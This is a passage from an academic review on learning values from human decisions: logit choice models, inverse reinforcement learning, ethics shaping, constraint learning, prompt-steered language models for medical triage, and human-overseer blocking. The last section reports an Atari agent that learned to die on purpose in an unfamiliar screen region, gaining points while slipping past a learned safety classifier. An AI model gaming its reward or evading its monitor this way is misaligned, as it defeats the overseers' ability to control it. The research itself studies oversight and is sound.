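Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) combined a strict ordering with logit models in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They asked 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, what an automated vehicle should do in unavoidable dilemmas. They excluded two who failed checks. Each person answered 24 of 30 written scenarios. The options varied in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, the legality of the vehicle's action and environmental harm.

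Their decision rule first compares physical harm. If one option risks at most a minor injury and the other risks serious injury or death, the vehicle takes the less harmful one. It uses the logit weights only when both options fall in the same harm group. The participants' choices never tested the first step, because no scenario offered a choice between the two groups. The researchers kept the groups apart because they expected physical harm to outweigh everything else.

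Every participant said that physical harm should always be taken into account, but this does not mean that it should always come first. Some participants said they would rather let someone over 80 die than leave a child with lifelong post-traumatic stress. A rule that always put physical harm first would forbid that choice if the child were physically unhurt.

The scale problem also affects this study. In dilemmas with serious injury or death, harming someone with no responsibility for the danger had a weight of −1.90, against −0.72 in the milder dilemmas. Gros and colleagues conclude that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake. But they fitted a separate model to each kind of dilemma, so if participants had only been more consistent in the serious ones, all the weights there would have been larger. Consistency can't be the full explanation, because the weight for high environmental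 harm was closer to zero in the serious dilemmas (−0.60) than in the milder ones (−1.00). It is still safer to compare the ratios between weights within each model than the raw weights.

To test the weights, the researchers fitted simplified models to four fifths of the choices, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. The models correctly predicted an average of 63.8% of the held-out choices (range 57.5% to 66.6%). Random guessing would score 50%, because the researchers left out the 3.4% of answers that rejected both actions. The models therefore captured a real pattern, but they got more than a third of the choices wrong. The researchers do not report splitting the data by scenario, so the models had probably been fitted to other people's answers to the same dilemmas. Accuracy on new dilemmas could be lower.

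Much of the unexplained part is disagreement between people. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.29, which means that two participants given the same scenario would have disagreed about 36% of the time if the two actions were about equally popular overall. Because the fitted models predict the same answer for everyone, even a perfect one could then be right at most about 77% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from people who would have answered differently on another day, as many did in the kidney-allocation studies.

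The gap between 64% and 77% may partly reflect faults in the models themselves. Participants said that a victim's responsibility mattered less when the victim was a child, and a model that only adds weights cannot represent this. Only 19% of participants thought that the six attributes covered everything relevant. Fatigue probably explains little of the gap, because a separate check found accuracy of about 70% for early, middle and late answers alike.

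### From single choices to sequences

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the choice model to sequences of decisions, in which each choice affects the next. It is used to infer a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, that would explain the observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the aim is to find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

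The researcher supplies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a set of recorded sequences. The researcher must also specify the discount rate, which is how much less the person values later outcomes. The output is a reward function, usually a set of weights on features of the situation.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the method needs a way to choose. The maximum-entropy version, which Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, adapt to learn norms, makes a sequence exponentially more likely the more reward it earns:

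P(τ | ω) ≈ (e^(ω·φ(τ)) / Z(ω)) × the product of the transition probabilities in τ

Here τ is a sequence, φ(τ) adds up its features, ω holds the weights, and Z(ω) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is to find the weights that make the recorded sequences most probable:

ω* = argmax Σ log P(τ | ω)

A computer starts with a guess at the weights and works out how someone with those weights would behave. It then compares that behaviour with the record, raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the record, lowers the weight of any that is less common, and repeats until each feature is equally common in both.

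In an invented example, a medic can treat a group of casualties in two orders. The first saves 2 lives on average but leaves people waiting for 60 minutes in total. The second saves 1.5 lives with 20 minutes of waiting. With weights of 1 per life and −0.02 per minute, the rewards are 0.8 and 1.1, and the predicted chance that the medic chooses the first order is about 43%. If the record shows that the medic chose it 70% of the time, the computer raises the weight on lives and reduces the penalty for waiting. But a weight of 1.7 per life with no penalty for waiting gives 70%, and so does a weight of 3.3 per life with a penalty of 0.02 per minute, so this one comparison cannot establish whether the medic minds people waiting.

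Glazier and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that part of the reward is known. Their example is a driver who has a destination but also respects speed limits, except perhaps in an emergency. The researcher supplies the reward for reaching the destination, and the method learns a penalty for each norm the driver seems to avoid breaking. Because the penalties are subtracted from a known reward, they are in the same units. In triage, the known part could be lives saved and the learned part a reluctance to abandon someone mid-treatment. Glazier and colleagues tested the method on grids where they had set the penalties themselves, so they could check the results against the true values, which nobody can do for a medic.

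### Goals and errors of reasoning

Inverse reinforcement learning depends on an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observers cannot derive this assumption from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is everything that turns the reward into actions, including the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

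Suppose a medic always treats the casualty who can be saved. The medic may want to save lives and reason well about how to do it. A medic who wanted lives to be lost, but always chose the action that least served that goal, would do the same, as would one who wanted nothing and acted by reflex. Watching the medic in more situations doesn't show which description is correct, because all three can be extended to fit whatever the medic does next.

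When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Reversing both the goal and the reasoning adds very little to a program, so the medic who wants to lose lives is about as simple to describe as the one who wants to save them. The medic who acts by reflex is close to the simplest possible to describe, since the program only has to list what the medic does. A realistic account of human error takes much more detail. For example, a well-known bias leads people to pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number. An accurate account would have to include how strong that effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

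There is a short proof that every reward function fits every behaviour. The claim about simplicity is less secure, because it depends on using a "reasonable" programming language and because Armstrong and Mindermann present the complexity of realistic accounts as a conjecture.

A designer can assume that medics are not trying to lose lives and failing, since nobody seriously suspects this. It is harder to interpret a medic who goes first to whoever is screaming, who may care about relieving distress or may be failing to notice the quiet casualties. The designer has to assume one or the other, because the machine should copy a value but correct an error. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they cannot be derived from observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and conclude that people must already share some of these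 assumptions. For triage, it would be better to have medics and ethicists write the assumptions down than to leave them inside an algorithm.

### Wrong assumptions about the human

Any assumption about human reasoning will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how wrong each one can be and still give useful results. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) compared the three most common assumptions by asking when a researcher who relies on one of them would still recover the right ranking of policies (complete rules for what to do in each situation).

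| Assumption | What the person does | Errors that leave the ranking of policies intact |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Always takes a best action | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Follows the logit model, with each action's long-run value | A wrong consistency parameter |
| Maximum causal entropy | Balances reward against keeping their actions varied | A wrong weight on variety |

The result for Boltzmann rationality means that researchers can misjudge how consistently a medic chooses and still rank the medic's policies correctly. If they only want to identify the best policy, they can be wrong about much more, as long as the medic takes the best action more often than any other. But a systematic bias can violate even that condition. A medic who always underestimates how many burn victims survive will usually leave them until last, and researchers will infer that the medic cares less about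 them.

Under each of the three assumptions, any error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities can make the inferred ranking wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even a tiny error in the discount rate removes any guarantee of a nearly correct ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the same ranking, they could not guarantee an error below 0.5. In 2022, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would be enough.

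Suppose the inferred reward function includes a false reward of 90 for bandaging a casualty and a false penalty of 100 one step later. At the assumed discount rate of 0.9, the later penalty counts as 90, so the two cancel and the predicted behaviour does not change. If the medic's real discount rate is 0.91, the penalty counts as 91 and the total is −1. False values a hundred times larger would total −100, which could outweigh everything the medic actually cares about. The data cannot rule out such values because they cancel at the assumed rate.

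Small errors in the recorded behaviour can be just as damaging. A medic who treats the survivable casualty 51% of the time behaves almost identically to one who does so 49% of the time, but their rankings are opposite. A researcher would need about 9,600 choices to distinguish a 51% share from an even split.

These are worst-case results, and an algorithm need not pick the worst reward function that fits. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the problems. A reward function based only on a short list of attributes, such as survival and pain, cannot include arbitrary rewards and penalties. However, this works only if the list includes the medic's real values, and it may omit loyalty to their own unit.

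### Evidence that narrows the ambiguity

Well-chosen contrasts can be more informative than a larger number of ordinary cases. A researcher testing for a strict ordering needs pairs with a small difference in the first consideration and a large difference in the second, like the new case in the table of casualties. To find an exchange rate, the researcher can look for the point at which the medic chooses each option half the time. Suppose casualty B's pain is five points worse, and the researcher raises casualty A's advantage in survival until the medic's choices split evenly. If that happens at 20 percentage points, one point of pain is worth four percentage points of survival. The two options have equal value at that point, so the medic's consistency does not affect the answer.

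Response times can help to separate consistency from strength of preference. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick choices, a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, while a more careful person sets a higher threshold. The log-odds of a choice depend on the product of preference strength and threshold, as in the logit model, but the time taken does not depend on the product alone. If one medic has twice the preference and half the threshold of another, both will treat the survivable casualty 80 times in 100, but the first will decide in a quarter of the time on average. These times cover only the decision itself, so researchers would have to subtract the time it takes to read the case and respond, which is easier with probes at a desk than during live work.

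Observing choices in several environments helps separate a value from a circumstance that always accompanies it. If the survivable casualty is also the nearest one in every exercise, moving the casualties around would show whether the medic is favouring survival or saving steps. But a reward function learned in one setting may not carry over to another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that two standard assumptions, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, leave little ambiguity as long as the researcher evaluates the reward function in the environment where it was learned. A reward function learned in a well-supplied hospital may therefore rank policies wrongly at a roadside with one stretcher.

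Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that observing choices in more environments cannot separate goals from errors. To separate them, researchers can model a bias explicitly and estimate it together with the values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work that did this for short-sighted planning and for a tendency to overvalue the immediate future. The estimate is only as good as the list of biases, because an unmodelled error will still look like a value.

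### Inverse decision modelling of clinicians

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, turned this approach into a general framework, with healthcare as a main application. They wanted to describe how clinicians decide, including their imperfections, because a hospital has to understand current practice before improving it. A reward function alone would not capture traits such as how aggressively or flexibly a clinician acts.

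In the framework, a clinician first turns observations into beliefs about the patient, and then turns those beliefs into an action. Either step can be imperfect. A clinician may overreact to a surprising test result, or may hold accurate beliefs but stick too closely to habit. The researcher fixes some parts of the description in advance and estimates the rest from behaviour. Jarrett and colleagues accept that the impossibility result makes some fixed assumptions necessary, but they don't think perfect rationality has to be one of them. They also favour simple models that a clinician can understand, such as one that divides dementia into a few stages.

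The researcher's assumptions determine what kind of difference the method can find. Suppose one clinician orders many more scans than another. If the researcher assumes that both weigh a correct diagnosis against cost in the same way, the difference will appear as a biased belief or a habit, but if the researcher assumes that both reason perfectly, it will appear as a difference in values. For an ethical baseline, it is better to measure beliefs separately where possible, for example by asking medics to estimate each casualty's chances, and then to infer values from what those beliefs leave unexplained.

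Clinicians can also look irrational because the record is incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who always choose treatment A for low blood pressure and treatment B for high blood pressure. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and the record omits blood pressure, the doctors appear to prefer B but choose A a quarter of the time. A logit model would estimate log-odds of about 1.1 in favour of B, which suggests a moderate and inconsistent preference, even though every doctor followed the rule without exception.

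Their method measures how much information would have to be missing for the clinicians to have acted well. It first fits one reward function to the recorded data. It then freezes that function and looks for the smallest adjustments, one set per patient, that make the recorded treatments look close to optimal:

minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖, subject to a limit on the mismatch between recorded and optimal actions

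Here zₙ is the set of adjustments for patient n. Large adjustments are a sign that the record may lack something the clinicians could see. The method can't recover the missing information, and it assumes that the clinicians were nearly right. If they were biased or had different values, the adjustments would reflect that too. Benac and colleagues acknowledge this and say that whether to attribute the adjustments to the record or to the clinicians depends on which the analyst trusts more.

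Other recent work assumes less about the quality of clinicians' decisions. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that clinicians' skills, hospitals' protocols and patients all vary, so recorded treatment is often far from optimal. It favours learning from comparisons between courses of treatment, which can rank two imperfect courses without treating either as a model to follow. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) deals with clinicians who reject an AI system's recommendation. A novice nurse practitioner may reject a drug because it is unfamiliar, while an experienced physician may reject it because the patient's potassium is too high. The recorded choice is the same, so the method estimates competence separately from preference. In triage, this requires a measure of competence that doesn't depend on which casualty the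 medic chose. Otherwise, medics who share the assessor's values will look more competent than those who don't.

A hospital that only wants to predict its clinicians' choices can do so without inferring their values. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) estimates the probability that clinicians will choose each treatment, given the patient's history. This estimate requires no assumption about whether clinicians reason well. But it gives little guidance for a patient unlike any in the record, because the hospital would then need to know what the clinicians were trying to achieve.

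## Training a system on recorded human decisions

Researchers have used human decisions to change a machine's behaviour in three main ways. Ethics shaping rewards a machine for doing what people usually do. Constraint learning infers what people avoid and penalises the machine for doing it. Attribute steering describes a person's tendencies to a language model without retraining it.

| Design | Human input | What it changes | Output | Main weakness |
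|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics shaping | How often people take each action in each situation | The reward during training | A policy that does the task and follows common conduct | Treats common conduct as right |
| Constraint learning | Whole sequences of actions, plus a known goal | Penalties that guide the machine | A set of penalties and a policy that respects them | Misses constraints that never affected anyone's route |
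| Attribute steering | Target levels on chosen attributes | The prompt, or the rule for picking an option | A choice with an explanation | Relies on correct labels or scores for the options |

### Rewarding a machine for acting as people do

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns to maximise its reward and ignores anything the reward leaves out. If the reward depends only on travel time, the agent will pass an injured person without stopping. A designer cannot list every ethical act that should be rewarded. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed that the designer write only the reward for the task and derive the rest from records of ordinary human behaviour. The people recorded need not be doing the same task as the agent. To train a supermarket robot, for instance, a designer could use records of people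 shopping or wandering about in any commercial district.

The method turns the record into a human policy, which gives the probability that a person takes each action in each situation. It then compares this with the agent's current policy and adds an extra term, H, to the task reward:

H(s, a) = −cₙ × D, if the agent is likelier than people to take action a, and people take it with a probability below τₙ

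H(s, a) = +cₚ × D, if the agent is less likely than people to take action a, and people take it with a probability above τₚ

H(s, a) = 0 otherwise

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's policy from the human policy in situation s. The designer sets τₙ close to 0 and τₚ high, and uses cₙ and cₚ to adjust the size of the penalties and rewards.

Suppose that 80% of people stop for an injured pedestrian and the agent stops 10% of the time. With natural logarithms, D is about 1.15. If τₚ is 0.7 and cₚ is 1, the agent receives an extra 1.15 each time it stops. This bonus falls to about 0.22 when the agent stops half the time, and to zero when it stops as often as people do.

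Wu and Lin tested the method in three simple simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the way, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one. The task reward covers only the milk and the number of steps, so 48,620 routes are equally good by that measure. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, without learning the task noticeably more slowly. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because they reacted only to babies next to them, while the robot learned to plan its route around later rewards.

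The other two simulations involved driving. In the first, the car had to avoid other cars, and the human data also reflected a rule against hitting wounded cats. The shaped agent hit far fewer cats, with no significant change in collisions. In the second, the car could rescue elderly people with dementia by driving through their positions. The shaped agent rescued many more of them but earned slightly less task reward because it had to change lanes to reach them.

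Wu and Lin generated all their data with a program instead of collecting it from people. The program mostly followed ethical rules they had written, such as comforting any crying baby on a neighbouring square with a probability of 0.95. The experiments show that the method can recover rules from behaviour that follows them. They cannot test the premise that most human behaviour is ethical, because Wu and Lin built that premise into the data.

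The premise fails wherever a bad habit is widespread. Suppose cameras record 100 drivers at a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, and 97 drive through. The designer has given the agent a small reward for giving way, so it currently stops 40% of the time. With τₙ at 0.05 and both multipliers at 1, ethics shaping subtracts about 0.75 whenever the agent stops, because only 3% of the recorded drivers did. It also adds about 0.75 whenever the agent drives through, so it would train the agent out of giving way.

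Wu and Lin recommend collecting data from people with diverse goals, so that the habits of any one activity have less influence. This would help if only delivery drivers ignored a crossing, but not when drivers on all kinds of trips ignore it. Recording another 10,000 of them would only make the estimate of the human policy more certain.

An action can also be rare for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics. Few drivers turn into a dead-end street, because few have any reason to. Because ethics shaping relies on counts, Glazier and colleagues expect it to find many constraints that don't exist. They also object that the designer has to set the thresholds and penalties by hand, which requires detailed knowledge of the behaviour the method is supposed to discover.

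For triage, the bigger problem is that the method has no effect when people disagree. If 70% of medics treat the survivable casualty and 20% treat the critical one, neither share is below a τₙ of 0.05 or above a τₚ of 0.9, so H is zero. Wu and Lin accept a limit of this kind, since they restrict the method to universal norms that do not depend on the agent's goal, but in triage the agent's task is to choose between casualties.

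### Learning what people avoid

Glazier and colleagues' own method infers penalties from recorded journeys towards a known goal. It adjusts the penalties until a simulated traveller behaves like the recorded ones, and looks for the smallest set that explains why people do not simply take the best route. A penalty can apply to an action, a place or a feature such as the colour of a square.

This avoids wrongly inferring a penalty for turning into the dead-end street. A driver who cared only about reaching the destination would not turn into it either, so no penalty is needed to explain why nobody does.

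The researchers tested the method on nine-by-nine grids. The scoring deducted 4 points for each straight move and 50 for breaking a constraint, and added 10 for reaching the goal. In some tests, moves went wrong 10% of the time. As in Wu and Lin's experiments, a program generated the demonstrations. With a suitable threshold for counting errors, the method almost never inferred a constraint that wasn't there, even with few journeys to learn from.

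The agent could also reuse what it had learned. After 50 journeys on one grid, the researchers moved the start, the goal, the coloured squares and the forbidden places, then supplied 50 journeys on the new grid. An agent that started with the old penalties learned faster and earned more reward than one that started without them. A penalty for a colour is still useful when the coloured squares move, much as a reluctance to abandon a patient would apply in a different hospital. However, the penalties were the same size in both grids, while medics' reluctance might vary between hospitals.

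The researchers counted only false alarms, not missed constraints. They explain that the journeys contain no information about a forbidden square if no sensible route passes near it. A machine that starts elsewhere or moves faster might find a route through that square and have no reason to avoid it. Similarly, a record of medics who never had an effective but dangerous drug would not show how cautiously they would use one.

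The strength of a constraint is also hard to measure. Suppose a traveller can either cross a green square or take a detour that adds two moves and loses 8 points. Under the maximum-entropy model, when every move works as intended, the log-odds of crossing are 8 minus the penalty for crossing. If travellers cross once in 100 journeys, the penalty is about 12.6. With a penalty of 20 they would cross about six times in a million journeys, and with a penalty of 50 practically never. A record of 100 journeys would almost certainly look the same with a penalty of 20 as with a penalty of 50.

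A medic who has never left a patient in the middle of treatment presents the same difficulty. The designer can tell from the record that the medic's reluctance outweighed whatever they could have gained by leaving, but not whether they would leave to save ten people. To learn that, the designer would have to find or stage cases with more at stake.

The method also assumes that people avoid things for good reasons. If medics avoid patients who don't speak their language, and the goal includes no reason to do so, the method will learn a penalty for treating those patients. It cannot distinguish this penalty from one that reflects a norm worth keeping.

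These small simulated worlds are typical of the field. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed attempts to make such agents behave ethically and classed 13 papers as drawing on "human expert values". Research teams rarely used the same test settings. They generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethical component, so a better result does not show that an agent behaves well.

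### Steering a language model through its prompt

Language models can read a triage scenario in plain words, so researchers do not need to build a grid or simulate thousands of attempts. They also do not need to train the model on medics' decisions, which are scarce. Hu and colleagues wrote two prompts for each attribute in their triage dataset, one describing a decision-maker who is high on the attribute and one describing a decision-maker who is low on it. An operator can switch to another target by changing the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

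In one scenario, the only emergency medical technician in a rural community has loaded a shooting victim into an ambulance that has room for one patient. A second victim is in equally serious condition. The police say that the patient in the ambulance is an armed robber who shot the other victim, a shop clerk. Keeping the robber counts as high continuing care, and swapping him for the clerk counts as low. When instructed to give continuing care a high priority, Meta's Llama 2 model chose to keep the robber. Its explanation included a recommendation to call another ambulance for the clerk, although the scenario never mentions one.

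A model may follow its default preference despite the prompt. To counter this, Hu and colleagues collected five answers with the prompt for the target and five with the opposite prompt, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose the target is low continuing care. With the matching prompt, three answers keep the robber and two take the clerk. With the opposite prompt, all five keep the robber. Keeping the robber scores 3 − 5 = −2 and taking the clerk scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the system takes the clerk. A majority vote on the first five answers would have kept the robber. Subtraction was essential in their tests, because taking five answers with only the matching prompt was no better than taking one.

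*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later divided the decision into steps. The model extracts the facts about each patient, rates how relevant each fact is to the target attribute and drops those with low ratings. It then calculates a total for each option, chooses the one with the highest total and writes an explanation. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate variations on the original 62 scenarios and selected 200 by hand.

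The table gives the share of answers that matched the label for the target. The two groups of results are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of scenarios.

| Work and model | Method | High targets | Low targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 2 13B | No steering | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| | Prompt | 79.6% | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| | Prompt and subtracted votes | 83.0% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
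| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o | No steering | 85.5% | 14.5% | 50.0% |
| | Prompt | 88.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% |
| | DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% | 79.3% |

Without steering, the average is 50% in both cases because the model gives the same answer whatever the target. If one option is labelled high and the other low, that answer is right for one target and wrong for the other. A steered model beats 50% if the prompt changes its answers in the right direction more often than in the wrong one.

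The same caution applies to In the Moment's own systems. McVay and colleagues report that the steered systems matched their targets better than the unsteered ones on all four of the programme's attributes, which is encouraging. But an unsteered system is easy to beat because it cannot adapt to different targets, and a steered system could come closer to its target than an unsteered one and still match it poorly. A harder test would check whether each steered system matches its target better than a second medic does.

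GPT-4o had a strong default. Without steering, it chose the option labelled high 85.5% of the time, and a simple prompt for the low option raised its accuracy on low targets only from 14.5% to 22%. DecisionFlow raised it to 68%, but that figure depends heavily on the threshold for dropping facts. Accuracy was 30.5% with a threshold of 0.1, 68% with 0.3 and 37.5% with 0.5. The main results match those for 0.3, so the researchers seem to have picked the threshold using the test scenarios, and DecisionFlow might do worse on new ones.

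*ALIGN* used the original triage dataset and raised average accuracy with prompts to between 65.7% and 75.3%, depending on the model. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 74.1% and one with seven billion scored 75.0%, so size made little difference. The best results, 80.7% and 82.6%, came from two versions of Kaleido, a model whose weights other researchers had trained on a dataset of human values, not on medics' choices.

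Some scores for single attributes are based on very few answers. Protocol focus has only three scenarios, each with a high and a low target, so a score of 83.3% means five correct answers out of six. The models are also old, and newer ones may follow such prompts better.

### Scoring the options separately

Few-shot comparative regression, the method in *Steerable Pluralism*, uses the model only to score the options, then applies a fixed formula to choose one. This lets it represent a medic who falls between "high" and "low" on an attribute, or who has to balance several attributes, which a prompt specifying only "high" or "low" cannot do.

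For each attribute, the model receives a definition, a scoring scale and five similar scenarios with their scores. It then writes its reasoning and scores all the options together. The system measures the distance between each option's scores and the target, and picks the nearest:

distance = √((score₁ − target₁)² + (score₂ − target₂)² + …)

The table applies this to the robber and the clerk, using invented scores and medics. Medic A's target is 0.8 for continuing care and 0.5 for moral desert (favouring patients who behaved well). Medic B's target is 0.4 for continuing care and 0.9 for moral desert.

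| Option | Continuing care | Moral desert | Distance from medic A | Distance from medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the robber | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Take the clerk | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

A system aimed at medic A keeps the robber, and one aimed at medic B takes the clerk. Both use the same scores, so the model does not have to process the scenario again for a new medic. Anyone who disagrees with the choice can check whether a score or the target is wrong.

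If a medic considers a factor irrelevant, the designer should leave it out of the target. Suppose a third medic has the same 0.4 for continuing care but thinks a patient's past behaviour is irrelevant. Without moral desert in the target, the distances are 0.5 for the robber and 0.3 for the clerk, so the system takes the clerk. A moral desert score of 0 should be reserved for a medic who prefers the less deserving patient. Using it here would change the distances to 0.54 and 0.95, and the system would keep the robber partly because he behaved badly.

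The same ambiguity affects the triage dataset. The prompt for low moral desert in *ALIGN* allows the model to decide by medical urgency instead. A model that follows this prompt will choose the innocent patient whenever that patient is in more danger, even if the answer key labels this choice as high moral desert. Some of the errors on low targets may therefore be mistakes in the answer key.

*Steerable Pluralism* tested its method on a collection of moral questions from Reddit with chatbot answers and on a dataset of rated responses from AI assistants, but not on triage. Its best results were 58.9% on the moral questions and 68.4% on the rated responses, compared with 54.8% and 57.2% for a prompt on the same model. Picking an answer at random would score about 50%, so the improvement over chance was small on the moral questions, which are closer to triage.

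In one check, they gave the prompt-based system five similar scenarios with the correct choice for the target, as a designer might present a medic's past decisions. This did not significantly improve accuracy, though examples with scores did help their own method. A choice shows only which option was chosen, while a score for each attribute also gives the model a scale to apply to the next case. The models in that check were small, so larger ones might learn more from choices alone.

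DecisionFlow also calculates a total, but chooses the highest instead of the nearest. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a paramedic can save either the probable bomber or a young bystander. He has minor injuries but has stopped breathing, and treatment would probably save him. She has severe fractures and may die even with treatment. The target is high utilitarianism, the tendency to seek the best overall outcome. The system multiplies the relevance of each fact by its score:

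bystander = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.625

bomber = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62

The first product concerns how critical the patient is, and the second the chance of survival. The system treats the bomber. The calculation is easy to follow, but the model made up the numbers. It gave survival a relevance of 0.85 for one patient and 0.9 for the other, with no obvious reason for the difference. The difference does not affect the result here, but it could in a closer case. Three people reviewed 80 of the system's decisions and found the most mistakes in the step that assigns relevance and drops facts.

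The scenarios' writers supplied the labels, so these percentages don't measure agreement with a medic. An accuracy of 84.7% means that the model's choice usually matched the writer's intended answer. To imitate a real medic, a designer would also need that medic's profile, and any error in the profile would add to the model's errors.

A single target also makes the system more consistent than the medic. With fixed scores, the nearest-option rule picks the same option every time, whereas a medic with a 70% preference for the survivable casualty sometimes chooses differently. A designer could restore the variation by drawing a new target from the medic's profile for each case. But if the variation is only noise, two patients with identical injuries would receive different treatment by chance.

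### One person, an average or a selected expert

A designer also has to decide whose decisions to copy. Most language models learn from many people's ratings, which trains them towards an average preference. *Steerable Pluralism* reports that models trained to predict such ratings did no better than chance on average across the full range of attribute targets. They did much better when every attribute was set to high, especially on the dataset about AI assistants, where most raters presumably want a helpful and correct answer.

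An average does have a statistical advantage when each person has answered only a few probes. Suppose that medics treat the survivable casualty about half the time, with individual rates that typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. An estimate from one medic's 12 choices has a typical error of about 14 points, so the group average predicts that medic better than the medic's own record does. A combination is better still:

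estimate = w × medic's own rate + (1 − w) × group average

w = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.144²) ≈ 0.32

The designer should give the medic's own choices about a third of the weight, which reduces the typical error to about 8 points. With 50 choices, they would get about two thirds.

Averaging people's decisions works when they vary around a common view, but when they disagree on principle, the average matches nobody's view. If half the medics treat the survivable casualty 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time, 12 choices would almost always be enough to tell which group a medic belongs to. The designer should therefore sort the medics into groups first and average each group separately.

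Averaging can also produce a decision that both camps reject. Suppose one camp always stays with the current patient, scored as 1 for continuing care, and the other always switches to the patient with better odds, scored as 0. A system that targets the average, 0.5, will split its time between the two patients if it can. Neither camp would do that, and both patients may die as a result.

When several attributes are involved, even a majority vote on each one can produce a profile that matches none of the decision-makers. Suppose three medics are each high on two of three attributes and low on the third, and each has a different low attribute. On each attribute, two of the three medics are high, so the majority profile is high on all three. A machine with this profile might have to follow protocol strictly, avoid risk and save the most people, even though each medic had given up one of these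 aims to pursue the other two.

Copying one person avoids these problems and makes it clear whose judgement the machine follows. It also copies that person's prejudices and lapses, and it requires far more data from them. Choosing a respected expert removes none of these drawbacks, and selectors who judge skill by whether they agree with the expert's decisions are selecting for shared views rather than skill.

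A designer could turn the choices on which nearly all medics agree into limits on the machine, and use a named medic's profile to settle the cases where they differ. Someone would still need to approve the limits, because wide agreement, such as that of 97 out of 100 drivers at the crossing, does not make a choice right.

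## Learning from an operator who intervenes while the system runs

A medic can also provide training data by supervising a machine while it runs. The machine proposes whom to treat next, and the medic allows the proposal, blocks it or substitutes another. A model then learns to predict the medic's response, so that it can block proposals the medic would reject or help retrain the machine. Unlike a record of the medic's own work, a record of interventions covers mistakes that only the machine would make. But it shows the medic's reaction to the machine's proposal, and the medic might have chosen differently without seeing one.

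### The human overseer in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a reinforcement learning agent to learn without ever taking a catastrophic action. Trial and error cannot guarantee this, because the agent has to make a mistake to learn from it. They used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

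Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For about 4.5 hours per game, the overseer watched every frame of slowed-down play and replaced any catastrophic action the agent chose with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to predict which actions the overseer had blocked. Letting a catastrophe through was worse than blocking a harmless move, so they had the Blocker block actions even at low confidence, as long as the agent could still learn the game. The Blocker then replaced the human for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

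There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight. An earlier Blocker had failed in Road Runner, where an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment because it then replays part of the easy first level. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to do this in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. The researchers, who had designed the experiment and acted as overseers themselves, spent 20 minutes correcting their labelling errors in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate then fell by a factor of 20.

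Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds). Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. An overseer who started with an agent that good would need 110 days to collect the same number of examples. Oversight therefore takes more time, and is presumably more tedious, as the machine becomes safer.

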